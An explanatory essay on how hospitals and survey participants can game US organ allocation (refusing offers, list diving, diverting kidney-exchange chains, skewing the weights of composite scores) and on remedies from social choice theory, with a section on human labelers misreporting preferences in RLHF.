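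The OPTN is developing a pathway of this kind for kidneys. Under one proposal, several hospitals would consider a hard-to-place kidney at the same time, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted. That would keep the order of priority and remove much of the delay that justifies skipping.

### Why hospitals refuse offers

Hospitals can also turn down organs that the allocator offers to their patients. They accept fewer than 1 percent of adult heart offers, although one heart can generate many offers, so the rate would be low even if hospitals were eager to accept. Many refusals are medically sound, but others may result from how regulators grade hospitals.

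The SRTR rates each transplant program on survival on the waiting list, how quickly patients get transplants and whether the organ still works after a year. A hospital with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts or even its certification. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this makes hospitals cautious, because one failed transplant can hurt a rating more than one success helps it.

The SRTR adjusts for difficult cases, but the adjustment may be incomplete. Suppose a patient has a 75 percent chance of surviving the next year without a transplant and an 85 percent chance with a risky heart. The patient would do better to accept the heart. But if the SRTR's model predicts 90 percent survival in such cases, the hospital will record, on average, one more death than expected for every 20 such hearts it accepts. Refusing can also hurt the hospital's ratings, because its patients get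 transplants more slowly and more of them die on the list, so the hospital's choice depends on which measure it worries about most.

Refusals weaken value weights because a patient's chance of a transplant depends on both the offers they receive and whether their hospital accepts them. A patient whose weight brings twice as many suitable offers gains nothing if their hospital accepts offers half as often. The differences between hospitals can be large. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) quotes kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain on a study that found a 16-fold variation across centers in how quickly patients receive kidneys.

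A hospital can also refuse a kidney for its higher-ranked patients and then accept it for a lower-ranked one, a practice known as list diving. According to *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, the OPTN doesn't track whether these choices were medically necessary.

If hospitals refuse organs to protect their ratings, they should be most cautious just before a reporting period closes. The SRTR's periods end in April and October. Using adult heart data from 2010 to 2024, Anagnostides and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in transplants and acceptance rates in May. This would fit with hospitals delaying riskier operations until a new period begins. They caution that unobserved medical or logistical changes could also explain the rise, and that establishing the cause would take more rigorous analysis. A similar rise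 after the October deadline would strengthen the case, but they describe a distinct pattern only in spring.

Proposed remedies include continuous monitoring, which would remove the deadlines, and credits for hospitals that accept more offers. Another option is to take away the right to refuse, but only alongside a better allocation policy, because when the ranking is poor, a refusal can send an organ to someone who will benefit more.

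### Removing patients and listing them twice

A hospital can also improve its figures by changing who is on the list. Anagnostides and colleagues found that about 20 percent of US adult heart candidates from 2010 to 2024 left the list for reasons other than transplant or death. In more than a third of these cases, the hospital judged the patient too sick for a transplant. Nearly another third were recorded as "Other", so the real reason can't be checked.

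A hospital might remove a patient who is about to die so that the death doesn't count against it. The 20 percent figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because patients also leave the list when they recover or transfer to another program. Removing dying patients gains the hospital nothing if the registry keeps following them after they leave the list and still attributes their deaths to the hospital. Hospitals can also avoid risky patients by never listing them, and regulators see almost none of those decisions.

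Patients can legally get around the allocator's geographic limits by registering at more than one hospital. Only 2.16 percent of the heart candidates studied did so, but 80.44 percent of that group received a transplant, compared with 73.06 percent of those registered at only one.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit. Patients who died soon after their first listing had no time to arrange a second, and those who did arrange one were probably healthier. Among patients who received hearts, those with several listings had waited a median of about 500 days since their first listing, compared with 61 days for those with only one.

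A comparison among multi-listed patients avoids part of this problem. The transplant rate was 76 percent when their hospitals were within 20 nautical miles of each other and 86 percent when they were more than 1,000 nautical miles apart. This suggests that access to a different supply of donors helps, although only 133 patients were in the most distant group. Multi-listed patients need money for extra medical evaluations and a way to reach a distant hospital quickly. Multiple listing can therefore give wealthier patients an advantage that the allocator's weights don't include. But banning it could harm hard-to-match patients who need access to more donors.

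### Declining a swap or diverting a chain

In kidney exchange, a hospital can report every pair honestly and then decline the parts of the clearinghouse's proposal it doesn't like. In the earlier pool, b1 and a2 compete to swap with a1, and a3 can swap with b2. Hospital A gained a transplant there by hiding a1, but it can get the same result after an honest report. When the clearinghouse proposes b1-a1 and a3-b2, the hospital declines the first swap, perhaps by citing a medical concern, and swaps a1 with its own a2 instead. It ends up with three transplants instead of two, and the b1 patient, whom the weights favored, gets no transplant.

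Declining is safer for a hospital than withholding because the hospital sees the proposal before deciding. The two strategies don't always work in the same situations, so a clearinghouse has to guard against both. In the seven-pair example, hospital A can gain a transplant by hiding v5 and v6 because this changes what the clearinghouse proposes for the other pairs. If it instead reports all its pairs and receives three transplants, it can't gain more by declining a swap afterward.

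Chains are easier to exploit than cycles. A hospital that pulls out of a cycle before surgery loses the kidney its own patient was about to receive. In a chain, the patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so the hospital can benefit first and then change the plan. Suppose the clearinghouse sends a non-directed donor's kidney to a1 at hospital A and plans to continue the chain through three pairs at hospital B.

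```
donor --> a1 --> b1 --> b2 --> b3
           |
           +---> a2 --> a3
```

The plan produces four transplants, only one of them at hospital A. After a1's patient has received a kidney, hospital A can claim that the chain has broken and give the kidney from a1's donor to a2's patient. a2's donor then gives to a3's patient. Hospital A gets three transplants instead of one, and the total falls from four to three. If the clearinghouse chose the original plan because the patients at hospital B had higher scores, those scores no longer affect who receives the remaining kidneys.

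Blum and Gölz call the necessary protection *matching-time incentive compatibility*. A hospital must not be able to gain by hiding pairs, by diverting a chain into its own pairs, or by combining the two. For diversion alone, this gives a simple test at each point where the chain reaches a hospital. Let r be the number of the hospital's other patients whom the planned chain will still serve, and d the largest number it could serve by keeping the next kidney. The hospital has no reason to divert the chain if

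$$r \ge d.$$

Here r is 0 and d is 2, so the plan fails. The number d must include pairs the hospital never reported, since the hospital can use those too. This protection also covers individual rationality, because a hospital that recruits a non-directed donor could otherwise keep the whole chain from the start.

The clearinghouse could pass the test by sending the chain through a2 and a3 first. If a3's donor could then give to b1, all six patients would receive kidneys. If not, the chain would end after three transplants, and the patients at hospital B would receive no kidneys, regardless of their scores.

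A clearinghouse could also try to catch false excuses. A single broken match is weak evidence, since most matches in the US national pilot fell through before surgery. National records cover all transplants, though, so a program could check whether patients from "failed" matches soon received kidneys through internal exchanges at the same hospital. It could also look for hospitals whose chains break unusually often. Penalizing a hospital by giving its patients lower priority would punish people who had no part in the decision, and it would override the value weights again.

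## Influencing the weights themselves

A hospital that dislikes how an allocator ranks its patients can hide cases, alter them or refuse offers. It can also try to change the ranking rule. US rule-makers have begun to replace broad categories with composite scores for allocating organs from deceased donors, and they set the weights partly by asking the public. Anyone can answer, including people whose own hospital or treatment depends on the result.

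### Turning comparisons into weights

A composite score multiplies a patient's rating on each attribute by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{ik},$$

where r_ik is patient i's rating on attribute k, from 0 to 1, and the weights w_k sum to 100. The OPTN calls this approach continuous distribution. As Anagnostides and colleagues describe, the OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, to calibrate the weights. Participants see two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and decide which should matter more if all else is equal. In the standard method, they also give a ratio from 1 to 9.

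Suppose a participant considers medical urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as closeness to the donor, and considers survival three times as important as closeness. Each entry in the matrix is the importance of the row's criterion divided by that of the column's.

| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
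| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| Closeness | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 10% |

Dividing any column by its sum gives the weights, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Real answers are seldom this consistent. If the participant had called survival five times as important as closeness, the columns would give different weights, and AHP would use a compromise between them, the matrix's principal eigenvector.

A common way to combine several people's answers is to take the geometric mean of each entry. Suppose five people all hold the view in the table, but the fifth works at a hospital with many donors nearby and exaggerates, saying closeness is nine times as important as each other attribute. The combined weight on closeness nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 percent, and the weight on urgency falls from 60 to 53 percent.

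### Which organs have composite scores

Only lungs have a national composite score in force.

| Organ | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lung | Composite score since March 2023, with temporary new weights since May 7, 2026 |
| Heart | Six urgency statuses; work on a composite score postponed |
| Kidney and pancreas | Older rules; composite scores in development but not in force |
| Liver and intestine | Older rules, with MELD for livers; no composite score in force |

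The kidney and pancreas committees published a concept paper in 2021 and asked for feedback in 2022. By the time of OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*, they were choosing attributes and rating scales. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency then directed the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA didn't list the organs affected, and it announced no restart in its August update (HRSA, 2026).

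*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, cites early analyses that found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the lung score.

### The fight over distance

In October 2025, HRSA documented a rise in out-of-sequence lung allocation that coincided with the introduction of the composite score. The OPTN's board responded on November 20 with an emergency vote to give more weight to "placement efficiency", which favors patients listed close to the donor (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025).

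| Goal | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.61% |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15% | 14.17% |
| Access for children and past living donors | 25% | 23.61% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

The change was larger than these weights suggest, because the board also replaced the formulas that convert distance into points. Under the old formulas, a patient listed 100 nautical miles from the donor had about 1.7 more points than one listed 1,000 miles away. Raising the weight to 15 percent would have increased that gap to 2.5 points. The higher weight and the new formula together increased it to (0.88 − 0.25) × 15 = 9.45 points, about as much as the highest possible scores for blood type and antibodies combined. Between 100 and 400 miles, the gap is still less than half a point.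 A participant who wants distance to count for more can therefore gain more by changing the shape of the rating scale than by raising the weight that people debate.

The OPTN aimed to shorten travel and reduce the number of hospitals near the top of each list, so that procurement organizations would find the list easier to follow. That may be sensible if the old order was unworkable. But the board changed the priorities after organizations had departed from them. If participants come to expect this response, they can get rid of a weight they dislike by ignoring it.

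According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the OPTN's lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the weights. The group urged patients in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* to help reverse the decision to change them, and it later partnered with a professional society for heart and lung transplantation. HRSA (2026) reported in May that the new weights were in effect and that the public could comment until July 3.

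Many of the comments under OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* oppose the change, and several share nearly identical passages. The number of such letters reflects how well a group has organized rather than how many people reached the same view independently, but their arguments still deserve an answer. The writers object that the board offered no evidence for using the emergency route and that early modeling had suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. A study by Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, reported in RT Magazine, found that patients who are hard to match, such as those with type O blood, lose more priority when distance counts for more.

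### How interests shape the answers

Anagnostides and colleagues expect staff at small rural hospitals to favor wider sharing, which gives their patients access to more donors, and staff at urban hospitals to oppose it. Some commenters on the lung proposal make a similar point, citing evidence that West Coast hospitals and some rural ones have fewer usable donors for hard-to-match patients.

But a rural hospital can also lose from wider sharing if its region has many donors and few patients. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, shows that merging regional lists can benefit every region by reducing waste, but that treating all patients equally often takes too many organs from high-supply regions. Suppose one region recovers ten organs but can use only eight locally, and another recovers four and needs many more. Pooling saves the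 two organs that would be wasted, so if the first region still gets eight, the second gets six and nobody loses. If equal treatment leaves the first region with five, its hospitals have good reason to ask for a high weight on distance. Okada proposes adjusting priorities so that no region ends up with less than it had alone, similar to the individual rationality guarantee in kidney exchange.

Participants can also influence which attributes the score includes. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of choosing between one-year and five-year survival after a transplant, and expect hospitals to argue for whichever makes their own results look better. A hospital with excellent surgeons but weak long-term care would prefer one-year survival. Its argument might still be medically reasonable, because one-year results are available sooner. Other participants therefore can't easily tell whether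 the argument is sincere.

### Priority for past donors

A tentative 2025 survey on heart allocation, which Anagnostides and colleagues cite, gave prior living donation a weight of 13.9 percent. The lung score gives it 4.72 percent, down from 5 percent before the board's change.

Anagnostides and colleagues argue that, for a fixed group of patients, the weight on past kidney donation should apparently be zero, because having donated a kidney doesn't make a patient's need for a heart more urgent. The answers therefore seem to reflect something other than medical need, possibly bias. But the researchers also point out that giving donors priority can reward people for donating other organs, such as a kidney, and so increase the future supply.

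Self-interest alone is a weak explanation, because very few respondents can expect to be past donors who need a heart. For the same reason, priority for a heart is a small incentive to donate a kidney, although it may reassure someone who is deciding. Respondents may simply feel that donors have earned priority. AHP records the weights respondents give but not their reasons, so the survey can't show which explanation is right. Evidence on whether such priority increases donation would help test the incentive explanation.

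The weight is also easy to misread because it sets how many points a past donor gets, while the number of hearts it redirects depends on how many past donors are waiting. A high weight on a rare attribute may have very little effect on other patients.

### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem says

Anagnostides and colleagues summarize the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem as showing that any reasonable voting rule is open to manipulation. The exact theorem covers rules that pick one outcome, without randomness, based on how a fixed group of voters rank the possible outcomes, where voters may hold any ranking. If at least three outcomes can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favorite among the outcomes that can win.

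If people could have any preferences over sets of weights, every deterministic method of setting the weights that allowed at least three results would be either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. This would be true even of methods that ask for numbers instead of rankings, such as AHP.

The theorem doesn't show how often someone can gain by lying, how much they can gain, or whether they know enough to do it. It also doesn't apply if the possible preferences follow a pattern that the rule can use, as they often do when there is a single weight.

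### Averages and medians

Suppose three participants want distance to have a weight of 5, 10 and 30 percent. If the OPTN takes the average, the result is 15. The third participant can do better by reporting 75, because

$$\frac{5 + 10 + 75}{3} = 30.$$

With the median, or middle value, the result is 10, and it stays at 10 if the third participant reports 75 instead of 30. That participant can lower the median by reporting less than 10, but that moves it further from 30. The participant who wants 5 cannot lower it, and the one who wants 10 is already satisfied.

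The median gives nobody a reason to lie if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each participant has an ideal value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. But the median ignores how strongly participants feel. If the third participant's patients would die without the higher weight and the others barely care, the result is still 10.

The guarantee weakens when a score has several weights that must sum to 100. Suppose three participants have these ideals:

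| Participant | Urgency | Survival | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The medians are 30 each and sum to 90, so the designer scales each up to 33.3. If participant 1 instead reports 80 for urgency and 10 each for survival and closeness, the median for survival falls to 10 and the others stay at 30. After scaling, urgency and closeness each get 43 percent. Participant 1 doesn't want closeness to gain weight, but the lie is worthwhile if urgency matters enough to them.

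Preferences over weights can also stop being single-peaked, because participants care about which patients receive organs, and the effect of one weight depends on the others. For example, a hospital might want less weight on distance when urgency has more weight.

### The same problem in training AI models

AI developers also have to combine the preferences of people who may disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of a model's answers. Developers fit a score to these choices, often with the Bradley-Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients, and then train the AI to give high-scoring answers.

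*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how this process can implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival ranked below it. A labeler can then help a favorite answer by marking its main rival as worse than answers they actually like less.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of exaggeration. One labeler values only feature X and another only feature Y. Answer a has 1/2 of each feature, while answer b has 3/4 of X and no Y. A method that adds up the labelers' estimated values chooses a, for a total of 1. If the first labeler pretends to dislike Y as much as the second likes it, Y cancels out and the method chooses b. The first labeler's payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to zero. In the worst case for one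 published method, a single strategic labeler can reduce the total value almost to zero.

Preventing this completely can also greatly reduce total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to everyone. Choosing the shared option yields a total of nearly 10, while a dictatorship, which chooses one labeler's favorite, yields about 1.

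Their alternative estimates each labeler's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature and allows for errors in the estimates by planning for the worst plausible case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of average value} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ and κ* measure how well those comparisons cover the relevant choices. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit on what a labeler can gain. Adding labelers reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second, so doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part level.

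The proof assumes that the system can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others. An organ allocator can't do this, because sending more organs to the most urgent patients may mean sending them farther. The kidney survey collected only 28 comparisons from each person, so a bound that shrinks with the square root of n wouldn't offer much protection.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools all comparisons without recording who made them. They prove that it becomes strategyproof in the limit where labelers' answers follow their preferences without random error, provided that the comparisons in training resemble those the model will face in use.

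These results are compatible because the methods use different information. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, a labeler only votes for one side in each comparison, and the model chooses between the sides with probabilities that depend on the votes. Labelers cannot exaggerate how much they care. The method in the example with features X and Y estimates the strength of each person's preferences, which people can exaggerate.

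Wojtowicz and colleagues also study random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen participant. It is strategyproof, but it can lose nearly all the value when a few people care strongly about one option and most slightly prefer the other. On real preferences about kidney allocation, it lost only a limited fraction of the value, because people disagreed more about how much things mattered than about which option was better. Freedman's method of drawing a new set of preferences for each arriving pair resembles random dictatorship. However, the proof doesn't directly cover kidney exchange, because a clearinghouse chooses among whole sets of swaps, not just between two patients.

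Payments are another option. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a classic scheme that charges participants for the loss their reports cause to others. Charging patients for influence over who gets an organ would be hard to defend. Hao notes in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) that the median is the popular method that doesn't use payments.

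### Safeguards for setting weights

A designer can ask people with nothing to gain, such as the online workers in the kidney survey, to set the weights. But patients may not accept priorities set by strangers who know little about transplantation and will never face the consequences. A panel of former patients and retired surgeons would know more, although its members might remain loyal to their old hospitals.

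Anagnostides and colleagues recommend asking people how they value total years of life, equal access between regions and help for the sickest patients, rather than asking them to choose a weight for distance. Analysts would then search for the weights that best achieve those goals. This avoids asking people to judge attributes "all else being equal" when the attributes are correlated, and it makes it harder for a hospital to see which answer helps its own patients. It would also separate the two explanations for the 13.9 percent, because people could say whether past donors deserve a reward while analysts used data to test whether the reward brings in more donors.

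Participants can still argue for goals that suit them, such as maximizing one-year survival rather than five-year survival. The analysts also gain influence, since their model determines which weights follow from the stated goals. They would need to publish the model so that others could check whether a small change in its assumptions leads to very different weights.

If 200 of 250 survey answers come from one hospital network, that network controls the median without exaggerating. To limit each group's influence, the OPTN could take a median within each group, such as surgeons, patients and donor families, and then a median across the groups. Flooding the survey would then affect only one group's figure. But somebody has to define the groups, and splitting one group in two would double its influence.

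A designer can also limit how much the result harms any participant. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize total value subject to a minimum for each participant, which in effect gives extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. Raising the minimum lowers the average. They don't show that this method is strategyproof, and participants could plausibly gain by overstating their losses.

None of these safeguards helps if a board can ignore the survey. The emergency lung weights expire in May 2027 unless the board permanently adopts, amends or replaces them after considering public comments. Several commenters want modeling and consultation before any future change takes effect. That would give opponents time to find errors, but it would also give every interested group more time to lobby and delay corrections when the existing weights are causing harm.
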